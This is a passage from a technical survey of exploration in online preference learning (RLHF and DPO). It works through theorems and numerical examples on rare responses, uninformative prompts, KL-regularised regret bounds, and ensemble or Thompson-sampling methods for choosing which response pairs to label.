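At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the response appears in about one query in 500, so the learner needs about 1,500 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it needs 100 comparisons to estimate the response's win rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, it needs about 50,000 queries. Nearly all of them compare more familiar responses with each other, which may be useful at first but becomes less so as the learner works out which of those are best.

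Generating more candidates helps only if the method then selects the rare response. With sixteen candidates per prompt, the rare response appears at least once about 1.6% of the time. If the method included it in the query whenever it appeared, collecting 100 comparisons with it would take about 6,300 queries instead of 50,000. Asghari and colleagues' standard online algorithm picks two of the sixteen at random, so it doesn't benefit from the extra candidates. It also samples each token from the five most likely, so it can't generate a response that needs a lower-ranked token at any step.

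Training can make a rare response even rarer. The KL-regularised solution multiplies a response's odds against the alternatives by $\exp(\hat\Delta/\beta)$, where $\hat\Delta$ is its estimated reward advantage. Suppose an everyday analogy has probability 0.001 under the reference policy, and its true reward is 1 higher than that of the usual textbook explanation. A reward model trained without any comparisons involving the analogy might wrongly score it 0.5 lower. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy for that reward model gives the analogy a probability of about 0.0000067. It would appear in about one query in 74,000, so collecting 100 comparisons that include it would take about 7.4 million queries.

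If the reward model scores a rare response too low, the policy writes it less often, which removes the comparisons that could correct the score. A score that is too high is easier to correct, because the policy writes the response more often and the oracle soon judges it. As the policy concentrates on one kind of answer, more of its pairs also become near-duplicates.

Missing a rare response matters only if a better policy would produce it often. In the example, the optimal policy for the true reward gives the analogy a probability of 96% at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=1$, that probability is only 0.27%, so finding the analogy would barely change the policy.

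In Aouad and colleagues' model, missing comparisons limit how much a policy can improve. They treat the rewards of different responses as independent random numbers. If a response is never compared, its expected reward remains the average, so a policy gains nothing on average by favouring it. With $M$ comparisons, the learner can learn about at most $2M$ responses, however many others exist. Their bound on improvement comes from how high the best of those $2M$ rewards is likely to be.

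### Uninformative prompts

Some prompts offer no useful pair of answers. If a policy always answers a simple arithmetic question correctly, asking the oracle to compare two of those answers teaches the policy little. The standard online methods still use such prompts because they take whichever one comes next from the pool. Even Asghari and colleagues' version, which chooses pairs by uncertainty, leaves the choice of prompts to future work.

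Das and colleagues prove that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a serious error in the final policy when the learner can make only a few queries. They construct a problem with $N$ prompts, each with the same two possible responses, $a$ and $a'$, where $a$ is always better. The learner can make $T$ queries, with $T$ much smaller than $N$.

The reward is linear in two features, with unknown weights $\theta^*$. All but one of the prompts are "good" prompts, for which the feature difference between $a$ and $a'$ is $z_g$. The remaining "bad" prompt has a different feature difference, $z_b$:

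$$\theta^*=\alpha\begin{pmatrix}1/2\\ \sqrt3/2\end{pmatrix},\qquad z_g=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad z_b=\begin{pmatrix}-1/2\\ \sqrt3/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The true reward gap is $\alpha/2$ on every prompt. The proof then takes four steps.

1. With $T$ much smaller than $N$, the learner probably never draws the bad prompt. The chance of missing it is $(1-1/N)^T$.
2. Das and colleagues set $\alpha=2\log(N-1)$. The better response then wins each comparison with probability $1-1/N$, so it probably wins all of them.
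3. The learner finds the weights that make these verdicts most likely, subject to a limit of $\alpha$ on the length of the weight vector. Every verdict concerns the first feature only, so the best fit puts all the weight there: $\hat\theta=(\alpha,0)$.
4. On the bad prompt, these weights predict a gap of $-\alpha/2$. The learner therefore chooses the worse response and loses $\alpha/2$ in reward.

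This happens with probability at least $1-2T/N$. With 10,000 prompts and 500 queries, the probability is at least 90%, and the loss on the bad prompt is about 9.2. The loss is "constant" in that it doesn't shrink as $T$ grows, as long as $T$ is much smaller than $N$. A single preference for $a$ on the bad prompt would correct the policy there.

The theorem only shows that such a problem exists. It also measures the policy by its worst prompt, which Zhao and Jun criticise for ignoring how difficult the rest of the problem is. The loss in this example is less than 0.001 when averaged over all 10,000 prompts. The result matters most when a rare prompt is important, such as one about an unusual medical emergency, and much less when the goal is average performance.

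The conference version (2025) states the result more cautiously, saying that uniform sampling "could lead to" a constant gap under a small budget. It also proves a lower bound of order $d/\sqrt T$ on the gap after $T$ queries for a $d$-dimensional problem. Its method of actively choosing prompts nearly matches this bound. At that rate, halving the gap takes four times as many queries.

### How much generalisation helps

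The main objection to these calculations is that language models don't learn about each prompt and response separately. Asghari and colleagues' training set has 200,000 different prompts with one comparison each, and their policies improve on 1,000 other prompts. That improvement depends on generalisation, so calculations for a single prompt describe a worst case.

Generalisation helps most with rare responses. If the learner had to learn each prompt separately, it would need 50,000 queries per prompt to compare the analogy 100 times. With a reward model that recognises analogies across prompts, it could pool the comparisons and would need about 50,000 queries in total. If analogies already make up 5% of answers to other science questions, about 1,050 queries on those questions would provide the 100 comparisons.

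Online RLHF has a further advantage because its reward model scores responses that the oracle never compares. In Asghari and colleagues' algorithm, a response type with probability 0.001 appears about twice among the 2,048 responses scored in each cycle, but in the queries of only about one cycle in eight. If the reward model has learned from other comparisons that such responses are good, the policy can start to favour them before the oracle has compared any directly.

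This doesn't help if the response type is rare on every prompt. Suppose a policy almost never asks a clarifying question. The reward model can still score one, but the score is an extrapolation that few or no verdicts have tested.

Generalisation can make near-duplicates and foregone conclusions more common, since each label helps the learner predict the results of other comparisons, and it does not make them more informative. Once the learner has learned from other prompts that the oracle prefers concise answers, another comparison between a concise answer and a wordy one is less useful. Comparing a correct answer with an incorrect one teaches little if the learner can already identify the correct one.

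For uninformative prompts, generalisation can help when what the learner learns from the sampled prompts also applies to those it missed. But it hurts Das and colleagues' learner, which fails because it generalises from the good prompts to the bad one. With 10,000 prompts, it predicts that the better response to the bad prompt has only a 0.01% chance of winning, whereas without any generalisation it would have no basis for preferring either response.

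Choosing prompts actively can catch this mistake. The learner is confident about the bad prompt, but it is even more confident about the good ones, where the predicted gap is twice as large. A rule that queries the prompt whose prediction is closest to 50% would therefore pick the bad prompt in this example. After a few labels on good prompts, Das and colleagues' method would also pick the bad prompt, because it queries the prompt with the greatest epistemic uncertainty and those labels give no information about the second feature.

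## When sampling from the current policy is enough, and when it is not

One proof shows that online DPO can stay at a poor policy for a number of queries that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. Three others show that learners can learn quickly without deliberate exploration. These results are compatible because the constants in the fast rates can also be exponential in $1/\beta$.

### A good response that online DPO never finds

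*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster et al., 2024) proves the negative result for a problem with one prompt and two possible responses. In each round, the learner samples a pair of responses from the current policy, a Bradley-Terry oracle compares them, and the learner exactly minimises the DPO loss on all comparisons so far. The measure of success is $J_\beta(\pi)$, the KL-penalised RLHF objective.

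Let $\pi^*_\beta$ be the policy that maximises this score. For every $\beta$ below $\tfrac18\log 2\approx0.087$ there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\pi_t)\ge\tfrac18\quad\text{for all } t\le T+1,\qquad\text{as long as}\quad T\le\tfrac12\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{8\beta}\Big).$$

"Constant" means that the probability doesn't shrink as $\beta$ does. The bound covers only 6 queries at $\beta=0.05$, which is harmless, but about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

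The method gets stuck because the reference policy almost never generates the better response. Suppose response A has reward 0, response B has reward 1, and the reference policy gives B a probability of $\varepsilon$. Until B appears, every query compares A with A. The DPO gradient for such a pair is zero, so B's probability stays at $\varepsilon$. With $\beta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=e^{-12.5}$ (about 4 in a million), there is a 37% chance that B never appears in 134,000 queries. The optimal policy nearly always generates B, and its objective is 0.875 higher than the reference policy's.

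The problem is easy for a learner that can choose its pairs. If it compared A with B eleven times and chose the one that won more often, it would pick B 95% of the time.

Xie and colleagues point out that the same conclusion holds for iterative and offline DPO. They also distinguish this failure from the gap between offline and online training that Guo, Tang and their colleagues measured. Fresh samples close that gap, but they don't fix this failure because they contain the same response as the old ones.

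### Why the number of queries is exponential

Moving nearly all of the policy's probability to B adds about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to the KL divergence, which costs $\beta\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in the objective. If B's reward is higher by $g$, the move pays off when $g>\beta\log(1/\varepsilon)$, or equivalently when

$$\varepsilon>e^{-g/\beta}.$$

If the policy still samples like the reference policy, B first appears after about $1/(2\varepsilon)$ queries on average. The rarest response worth having therefore takes about $\tfrac12e^{g/\beta}$ queries to find. For $g=1$, that is one or two queries at $\beta=1$ and about 11,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

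A large $\beta$ avoids the problem partly by reducing how much a learner can gain from finding rare good responses. A learner that never finds the everyday analogy from the earlier example, with reference probability 0.001 and $g=1$, falls short of the best objective value by only 0.0007 at $\beta=1$ but by 0.31 at $\beta=0.1$. A developer who wants training to bring out behaviour that the reference model rarely shows needs a small $\beta$, which is where passive sampling has the most trouble.

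### How a common response can disappear

Xie and colleagues warn that when $\beta$ is small, drawing both responses from the current policy can stop a learner from exploring, even if the reference policy covers the responses well.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives A and B probability one half each, B is better by 1, and rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1. A has a 27% chance of winning the first comparison with B. If A wins, the maximum-likelihood estimate is that A is better by 1, the largest gap allowed. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy for that estimate still gives B a probability of 27%, and about 39% of later queries compare A with B. At $\beta=0.1$, it gives B a probability of 0.000045, and the learner needs about 11,000 queries, on average, before it compares A with B again and can correct the estimate.

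XPO, the exploring algorithm from Xie and colleagues, samples one response from the current policy and, in its basic form, the other from the reference policy. In this example, about half of its queries would still compare A with B after the unlucky verdict. However, sampling from two different policies can produce the lopsided pairs that Chen and colleagues warn about.

### Logarithmic regret without an exploration bonus

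The positive results concern greedy learners, which follow the current reward estimate and add no bonus for uncertain responses. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse a greedy learner that also pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. They measure KL-regularised regret, which adds up the shortfall in the RLHF objective over all rounds:

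$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{KL}}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\pi_t)\big].$$

This is the same shortfall that Xie and colleagues show can stay above 1/8. Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{KL}}(T)\le\frac4\beta\,e^{2/\beta+1}\;d_{\mathrm E}\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d_{\mathrm E}$ is the eluder dimension, which roughly measures how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier comparisons can still mispredict a new one. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the learner fits and optimises exactly, and that the true reward is one of the candidates (realisability).

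Regret that grows with $\log T$ grows very slowly. Over a million rounds, $\log T$ is about 14, while the $\sqrt T$ typical of ordinary bandit problems is 1,000. Earlier methods for the same objective also reached the logarithmic rate, but they used optimism, which means acting on the most favourable reward estimate that the data allow. Optimism usually requires confidence bounds that take a lot of computation.

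The KL penalty explains the faster rate. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner commits to one response, and a small error in the rewards can make it commit to the wrong one. Its loss is then proportional to the error. With the penalty, the best policy spreads its probability smoothly according to the rewards, so a small error in the rewards shifts the probabilities only a little. The loss is at most

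$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac1\beta\,\mathbb E\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big],$$

where the average is over responses from a policy between the two. For example, take two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with $\beta=1$ and a true reward gap of 1. Overestimating the gap by 0.1 costs about 0.001, and overestimating it by 0.2 costs about 0.004. If the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$, the loss in round $t$ shrinks as $1/t$, and these losses add up to about $\log T$.

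### The exploration that the penalty provides

That argument needs accurate rewards for the responses that the optimal policy would write, but the learner has data only on the responses it sampled. The KL penalty links the two. If every reward lies between $-B$ and $B$, the exponential term in the optimal policy is at least $e^{-B/\beta}$ and the normalising constant $Z(x)$ is at most $e^{B/\beta}$, so

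$$\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\ge e^{-2B/\beta}$$

for every response. However badly the learner misjudges a response, its policy never stops writing it altogether, which gives the learner some exploration for free.

The factor depends heavily on $\beta$. With $B=1$, it is 0.14 at $\beta=1$, so a response that the reference policy generates 10% of the time keeps a probability of at least 1.4%. At $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 2 in a billion, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

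For rewards between 0 and 1, the case that Wu and colleagues study, the range is half as wide and the factor is $e^{-1/\beta}$. Their regret bound has an exponential constant because the proof repeatedly uses this factor to turn accuracy on one policy's responses into accuracy on another's. The main text gives the constant as $e^{1/\beta}$, but the explicit bound in the appendix has the larger $\tfrac4\beta e^{2/\beta+1}$, which is about 80 at $\beta=1$ and 53 billion at $\beta=0.1$. Since the regret in one round can't exceed 2, the bound at $\beta=0.1$ is trivial for the first 26 billion rounds, even if all its other factors equal 1.

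Wu and colleagues also prove logarithmic regret for oracles whose preferences contain cycles. The constant there is larger still, about 130,000 at $\beta=1$.

### Judging only the top-ranked response

KL-regularised regret penalises a learner for every error in the policy's probabilities. Kang asks for less. His temperature-zero regret looks only at the response that the fitted reward ranks highest, and counts how much worse it is than the truly best response:

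$$\mathrm{Reg}_0(T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\big[r^*(x,y^*(x))-r^*(x,\hat y_t(x))\big],\qquad \hat y_t(x)=\arg\max_y\hat r_t(x,y).$$

The name comes from sampling at temperature 0, where a model always gives its top choice. A reward model can have zero regret in this sense while the policy's probabilities are still fairly inaccurate. The measure suits a developer who uses the reward model to pick the best of several candidates, although no one can search all possible responses for the true maximum.

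Kang proves that the expected total of this regret stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. Unlike Wu and colleagues, he samples both responses from the current policy, as standard online RLHF and online DPO do. The result covers both methods because their exact greedy versions produce the same policies. For offline learning from response pairs sampled from the reference policy, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

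The proof for pairs has four steps.

1. Kang assumes a margin. Under every reward function in the learner's class, the best response to a prompt beats all the others by at least some fixed amount. Together with a technical condition that keeps the class from being too large, this means that a fitted reward either picks a best response on essentially every prompt or has an average regret above some minimum.
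2. A reward function with positive regret also predicts preference labels worse than the true reward does. On pairs from the reference policy, its average loss is higher by at least some amount $\gamma_0$.
3. On pairs from the current policy, the difference is at least $e^{-4B/\beta}\gamma_0$, because each of the two responses keeps at least $e^{-2B/\beta}$ of its reference probability.
4. The chance that a wrong reward function still fits the data best therefore falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Adding up these chances over infinitely many rounds gives a finite number.

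The finite limit on total regret can be enormous. The decay rate in step 4 depends on the square of the difference in step 3, so the limit contains a factor of $e^{8B/\beta}/\gamma_0^2$. With $B=1$, $e^{8B/\beta}$ is about 3,000 at $\beta=1$ and $5.5\times10^{34}$ at $\beta=0.1$.

In the two-response problem, total regret can be bounded even when learning is very slow. Suppose B has reference probability 0.001, $\beta=0.1$, and the learner considers only two reward functions. In one, B is better by 1, and in the other, A is better by 1. As long as every query compares A with A, both functions fit the data equally well. If the learner breaks the tie in favour of A, its policy gives B a probability of about 4.5 in 100 million. If B is in fact better, the learner ranks A first and loses 1 in every round until B appears, which takes about 11 million rounds on average. The total regret is bounded,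 as the theorem requires, but it is at least in the millions.

Kang's offline guarantee has no $\beta$-dependent factor because the reference policy supplies all the pairs. The guarantee still depends on the reference policy through $\gamma_0$. If that policy rarely generates a good response, few pairs contain that response, so $\gamma_0$ is small and the exponential decay is slow.

The margin assumption is the hardest to accept for language, where many different wordings are equally good. Kang suggests reading it as a condition on candidate responses that differ enough for users to notice. But he requires the margin for every reward function the learner might fit, not just the true one, and his own simulation violates this because it includes a reward function that scores all responses equally. Regret still fell to almost zero well before round 100. That simulation had six responses, a uniform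 reference policy and values of $\beta$ between 1/3 and 1, so no response was rare and no mistake by the learner could make the policy stop sampling one.

### How each batch can improve the next

Kim and colleagues track how the sampling policy changes during training in batched on-policy DPO. They measure success by the distance between the learned policy's parameters and those of the KL-regularised optimum. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that optimisation is exact, and that the optimum belongs to a class of policies that adjust the reference probabilities using a weighted sum of known features.

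A coverage coefficient $C$ describes how well the sampling policy's responses reveal the differences that matter for the target policy. It is 1 when the two policies are the same, and large when some contrast between responses is common under the target policy but rare under the sampling policy.

The theorem guarantees that each batch makes the next one more informative if the batch size exceeds roughly the worst value of $C$ near the start of training. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches the level that the batch size allows. An offline learner keeps the coverage it started with. To bring the error down to $e$, it needs on the order of $C/e^2$ comparisons in the worst case, whereas on-policy DPO needs about

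$$\max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{e^2},\;C\log\frac Re\Big\},$$

where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the reference policy, measured in the weights on the features.

Suppose $R=10$, the target error is 0.1, and $C=e^{10}\approx22{,}000$, the order of magnitude $C$ can reach in the worst case. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, offline learning needs about 2.2 million comparisons, while on-policy DPO needs about 110,000, in about five batches of 22,000.

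But the learner needs a first batch of data before any of this improvement begins. Kim and colleagues say this initial requirement is unavoidable when the reference policy supplies the first samples, citing the lower bound of Xie and colleagues. Kim and colleagues' own result applies once the learner has enough data to get started.

The same paper also shows that the dependence on $C$ comes from passive sampling, not from the problem itself. A second algorithm draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, designed so that no reward difference stays very uncertain. It converges in two rounds, and the number of comparisons doesn't depend on $C$. Computing the fixed distribution requires going through every prompt and its possible responses, so the algorithm is more a benchmark for what good pair selection could achieve than a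 practical method.

### How the negative and positive results fit together

A regret curve can rise linearly for 134,000 rounds and then flatten. The linear part matches what Xie and colleagues describe, and in the long run the curve satisfies the bound of Wu and colleagues. Rates such as $\log T$ describe the curve's shape for very large $T$, so a developer with a fixed budget may use it up before the curve flattens.

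For rewards between 0 and 1, the table compares the two bounds with the number of queries passive sampling needs to find the rarest response worth having.

| $\beta$ | Queries for which online DPO can stay stuck, from Xie and colleagues | Queries to find the rarest worthwhile response, $\tfrac12e^{1/\beta}$ | Constant in the regret bound of Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not covered | 1.4 | 80 |
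| 0.1 | Not covered | 11,000 | 53 billion |
| 0.05 | 6 | 240 million | $5\times10^{19}$ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | $1.3\times10^{43}$ | $8\times10^{89}$ |

The lower bound understates how badly passive sampling does on the worst two-response problems, and the upper bound probably overstates it. Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs an exponential constant, but the two-response problem suggests it does. Their learner also starts by drawing both responses from the reference policy, and if it keeps doing so while the verdicts are uninformative, it waits just as long for B to appear. The true exponent could still be closer to $1/\beta$ than to the $2/\beta$ in their bound.

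### What decides whether passive sampling is enough

The two-response calculation gives a rough test of whether passive sampling is enough. With $N$ queries, passive sampling has about a 95% chance of showing the oracle a given response if that response's probability stays above $3/(2N)$. A response with a reward advantage of $g$ is worth having if its reference probability is above $e^{-g/\beta}$. Passive sampling is therefore likely to miss a valuable response only if that response's reference probability is between $e^{-g/\beta}$ and $3/(2N)$.

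With 50,000 queries, the first value is 3 in 100,000. For $g=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the second is 4.5 in 100,000, so the oracle will probably see every worthwhile response at least once. Halving $\beta$ or doubling $g$ lowers the second value to 2 in a billion, so a response could be worth finding but far too rare to find. Kim and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for the KL coefficient, so under ordinary settings the second value can be above or below the first.

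Four features of the task matter in this test and in the theorems. The reference policy determines how rare the good responses are at the start. The reward range $B$ and the KL coefficient $\beta$ matter through their ratio $B/\beta$, which determines how rare a response can be and still be worth having, and how far one mistake can suppress it. The margin between the best response and the rest determines how many comparisons the learner needs after a response has appeared. A small margin makes the best response hard to identify, but choosing the wrong one then loses little reward.

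Real training departs from the theorems in ways that can help or hurt.

- The exact solution for a small $\beta$ can nearly eliminate a response after one verdict, but a few small gradient steps change the policy much less. A neural network can therefore keep more variety than the theory allows for.
- Generalisation across prompts means that the reference probability that matters is often that of a kind of response, such as an everyday analogy, and not of one exact text.
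- Restricting the sampler, as Asghari and colleagues do with their top-five rule for tokens, removes the free exploration for the excluded responses, however large $\beta$ is.
- The minimum of $e^{-2B/\beta}$ applies relative to a fixed reference policy, so the moving anchor in the same algorithm doesn't provide it.
- If the reward model can't represent the true reward, realisability fails and none of the positive guarantees apply as stated.

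A developer can measure some of these features but not the most important one, because good responses that the policy has never written don't appear in the comparison data. If a run stops improving, the developer can't tell from its comparisons whether it has reached the best policy or has never sampled the responses that would improve the policy.

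## Choosing pairs by uncertainty about the reward

Passive sampling compares whichever two responses the policy generates. A learner that estimates its uncertainty about the responses' rewards can choose better queries by selecting pairs whose preference labels it can't yet predict.

### Thompson sampling on a small bandit

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a rule for bandit problems. The learner keeps a posterior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions given the evidence so far. In each round, it samples a reward function from the posterior and chooses the response with the highest reward under that function.

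Suppose a prompt has only two responses, a textbook explanation and an everyday analogy. The learner knows that the explanation has a reward of 1, and believes that the analogy has a reward of 2 with probability 20% and 0 otherwise. The analogy's expected reward is 0.4, so a learner that always chose the response with the highest expected reward would never try it. Thompson sampling chooses each response with its posterior probability of being the best, so it tries the analogy with probability 20%.

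The probability that the analogy is better rises from 20% to 40% if the oracle prefers it, and falls to 8% if the oracle prefers the other response. As evidence accumulates, the posterior concentrates on one reward function, and exploration declines without a preset schedule.

None of these numbers depends on how often the reference policy writes the analogy. An ideal Thompson sampler would try the analogy in 20% of rounds even if the reference policy wrote it in only one response in a million. Practical versions of Thompson sampling lose most of this advantage.

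### Why the second response depends on the goal

Liu and colleagues choose the first response in each duel by Thompson sampling. They have two rules for choosing the second, one for each of the two goals distinguished in bandit theory.

When the aim is to serve users, the algorithm draws another reward function and takes its best response, repeating the draw until the response differs from the first. When the aim is to get the best final policy from paid labels, it takes the response $b$ whose predicted result against the first response $y$ is most uncertain:

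$$y'=\arg\max_{b}\;\mathrm{Var}_{r}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,b)\big)\big].$$

The variance is over reward functions drawn from the posterior. The table shows how the rules can differ when the posterior consists of three equally likely reward functions.

| Response | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 | Reward function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook explanation | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Everyday analogy | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
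| Short poem | -1.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

Suppose the first draw selects the textbook explanation. The rule for serving users must then pair it with the analogy, since no reward function ranks the poem first. Both responses are good, but the predicted result is already close to a tie. Under the three reward functions, the textbook explanation's chance of beating the analogy is 0.55, 0.475 and 0.55, which has a variance of about 0.001. Its chance of beating the poem is 0.95, 0.88 and 0.52, with a variance of 0.035, so the rule for paid labels chooses the poem. The poem is a bad answer to show a user because two of the three reward functions score it far below the other responses, but it is useful to show an annotator because the three predictions differ so much.

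Liu and colleagues give two reasons for not using the first rule with paid labels. It can keep choosing responses whose rewards are high with little uncertainty for a long time, while potentially better ones go untested. It also pairs responses of similar quality, which they say produces smaller gradients when the policy trains on those pairs.

### Making Thompson sampling workable

This algorithm can't run as written on a language model, because nobody can compute the exact posterior over reward functions for a large neural network or search every possible response for the best one. Even with an exact posterior over rewards, we would still need a model to write the responses.

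SEA (Sample-Efficient Alignment), Liu and colleagues' practical version, approximates each of these. When labels are paid for, it takes prompts in batches of 128 and processes each one as follows.

1. The current policy writes 20 candidate responses at a sampling temperature of 0.7.
2. The algorithm picks one of 20 reward models at random and takes the candidate with the highest score as the first response.
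3. It takes as the second response the candidate whose predicted result against the first varies most across the 20 reward models.
4. The oracle labels the pair with probability 0.7. Otherwise, a randomly chosen reward model labels it. The oracle labels everything for the first 1,000 samples, while the reward models are still poor.
5. The reward models train on five random batches drawn from all the oracle's labels so far.
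6. The policy takes a step on the new pairs, using DPO or a similar loss.

### An ensemble in place of the posterior

The 20 reward models form an ensemble, a set of models that fit the same data from different starting points. Picking one at random stands in for a draw from the posterior. In SEA, the models share one frozen transformer with 0.4 billion parameters, which turns the prompt and response into a vector of features. Each model has its own small network, called a head, that maps those features to a score.

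All the heads train on the same labels, so they tend to agree about responses like those the oracle has compared. About unfamiliar responses they can disagree, because their random initial weights still affect their scores. That disagreement is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Long training could make the heads too similar, so SEA pulls each one towards its own initial weights $\phi_k^0$:

$$\mathcal L(\Phi)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\mathcal L_R(\phi_k)+\lambda\,\lVert\phi_k-\phi_k^0\rVert\Big).$$

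Here $\mathcal L_R$ is the usual reward-model loss, $K=20$ and $\lambda=0.5$. Liu and colleagues print the second term with a minus sign, which would push the heads away from their initial weights, but in the text they describe it as pulling the heads towards those weights.

Asghari and colleagues preserve disagreement differently. Each of their 100 ensemble members adds the outputs of two small networks. One stays fixed at its random initial weights, and the other trains on the preference labels. The trained network can cancel the fixed network's output where there is data, but elsewhere the random scores remain. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the reward model's 9 billion parameters.

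An ensemble only roughly approximates the posterior. If a response has a 1% chance of being the best and 20 heads were independent draws from the true posterior, there would be an 82% chance that no head ranked it first. Thompson sampling would then not choose that response until training changed the heads. The heads also share a transformer. If its features don't distinguish a program with a subtle bug from a correct one, every head gives the two programs the same score, and the ensemble shows no uncertainty about which is better. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

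*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) identifies biased approximate Bayesian inference in large language models as an obstacle to choosing data by the preference model's uncertainty. Its method, BAL-PM, therefore also favours prompts from sparsely covered parts of the feature space, which helps keep a batch from testing the same uncertainty many times.

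### Searching candidates and mixing labels

SEA searches only the 20 candidates and picks both responses from them. It generates ten times as many responses per prompt as online DPO, but scoring them takes little compute because the heads share the transformer's output.

The search works well only if the policy writes responses that the sampled head would score highly. Liu and colleagues argue that a policy trained on oracle labels alone tends to average over the heads' differences. One head might score analogies very highly, but if the policy seldom writes them, few candidates will contain any. Labels from individual heads push the policy towards responses that at least one head scores highly, so the candidates cover more of the ensemble's disagreements.

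These labels also train the policy without a query. They come from separate models trained on every earlier verdict, whereas an online DPO policy gains nothing on average from labels sampled from its own implicit reward. The labels can still be wrong, so SEA never trains the heads on them. Liu and colleagues compare this arrangement to Dyna, a 1990 reinforcement-learning design in which an agent learns from both real experience and experience simulated by its own model of the world.

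### The most disputed pair among sixteen

Asghari and colleagues drop the Thompson step and consider every pair. Their policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, as in their ordinary online algorithm, which gives 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the 100 ensemble members predict the probability that the first response wins. The algorithm queries the pair with the largest variance:

$$(y_*,y'_*)=\arg\max_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{Var}_{Z}\big[p(y\succ y'\mid x,Z)\big],\qquad Z=1,\dots,100.$$

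With three members instead of 100, predictions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have a variance of 0, while predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have a variance of 0.107. Both sets average 0.5, so a rule based on the average would treat the two pairs alike, even though the members agree that the first is a tie and disagree about the second. Predictions of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 have a variance of 0.0003, so choosing pairs by variance also avoids those whose winner the members already agree on.

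The rule uses the variance of the predicted probability, not of the reward gap, which matters in the earlier example from Zhao and Jun. If two members predict gaps of 2 and 8 for one pair, and -0.5 and 0.5 for another, the variance of the gap is 9 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second. But the variance of the predicted probability is 0.0035 for the first and 0.015 for the second, so the rule queries the second pair, whose winner is less certain.

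The pair with the highest variance isn't always the most informative one. When the predictions $p$ disagree only slightly, expanding the label's entropy to second order around their average $\bar p$ gives an expected information of about $\mathrm{Var}(p)/\big(2\bar p(1-\bar p)\big)$. At equal variance, a pair with $\bar p=0.95$ therefore gives about five times as much information as one with $\bar p=0.5$. So the variance rule favours close contests more than a rule that maximised information would. That may suit policy training, since the label on a close contest is more likely to change which response the policy should favour.

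The rule doesn't depend on how good the responses are. If the ensemble is uncertain which of two poor answers is worse, the algorithm may select that pair for labeling, whereas SEA always includes a response that one head ranks first. Liu and colleagues tested a similar pure-uncertainty rule, which used the variance of the reward gap, and it produced a slightly weaker final policy than SEA's rule for choosing which pairs get paid labels. Part of that result might be due to using the variance of the reward gap instead of the variance of the preference probability.

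Asghari and colleagues compare two online algorithms in a way that makes the effect of pair selection fairly easy to isolate. Both sample responses in the same way and train the policy by similar rules, but the first queries a random pair and the second queries the most disputed pair. The second also replaces the reward model's linear output layer with a small network. They report that this replacement didn't improve their other algorithms, so it probably doesn't explain the difference in results.

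### A selection rule without an ensemble

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) chooses queries using only the DPO policy. The rule first scores prompts by the policy's predictive entropy, which it estimates from $N$ sampled responses:

$$\mathcal H(x)\approx-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y^n\mid x).$$

It then scores each pair of responses by the margin between their implicit rewards, which measures how confidently the policy predicts a winner. The method requires no reward model and no change to the architecture or training loss, so a developer can add it to an existing DPO pipeline. It also chooses which prompts to use, unlike SEA or the algorithm from Asghari and colleagues.

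However, entropy measures how varied the policy's responses are, which can have little to do with uncertainty about their rewards. A request for a poem has high entropy even if the learner can predict the oracle's preferences between poems exactly. A factual question that the policy always answers in the same wrong way has low entropy. The estimate also sums the log-probabilities of the tokens, so it favours prompts with long answers. At an average of 0.5 per token, a 100-token answer contributes 50 and a 10-token answer contributes 5.

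The margin comes from a single model, so it can't distinguish a pair that many comparisons have shown to be tied from one the policy has learned nothing about. An ensemble can in principle, because its members' predictions should agree for the tied pair and disagree for the unfamiliar one.

### Deciding whether to ask

SEA skips about 30% of queries at random. A learner can instead skip queries whose answers it can already predict. Ji and colleagues developed a theoretical algorithm for this, APPO, and a practical one, ADPO.

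APPO assumes that rewards are linear in known features. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in round $t$, and let $\Sigma$ be a matrix that adds up $d\,d^\top$ over all earlier queries, plus a small starting value. The algorithm queries the oracle only if

$$\sqrt{d_t^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}d_t}>\Gamma.$$

The left-hand side is small when earlier queries have covered similar feature differences. Suppose there is one feature, every pair differs by 1 in it, and $\Sigma$ starts at 1. After $n$ queries the uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$, so with $\Gamma=0.1$ the algorithm makes 99 queries and then stops querying.

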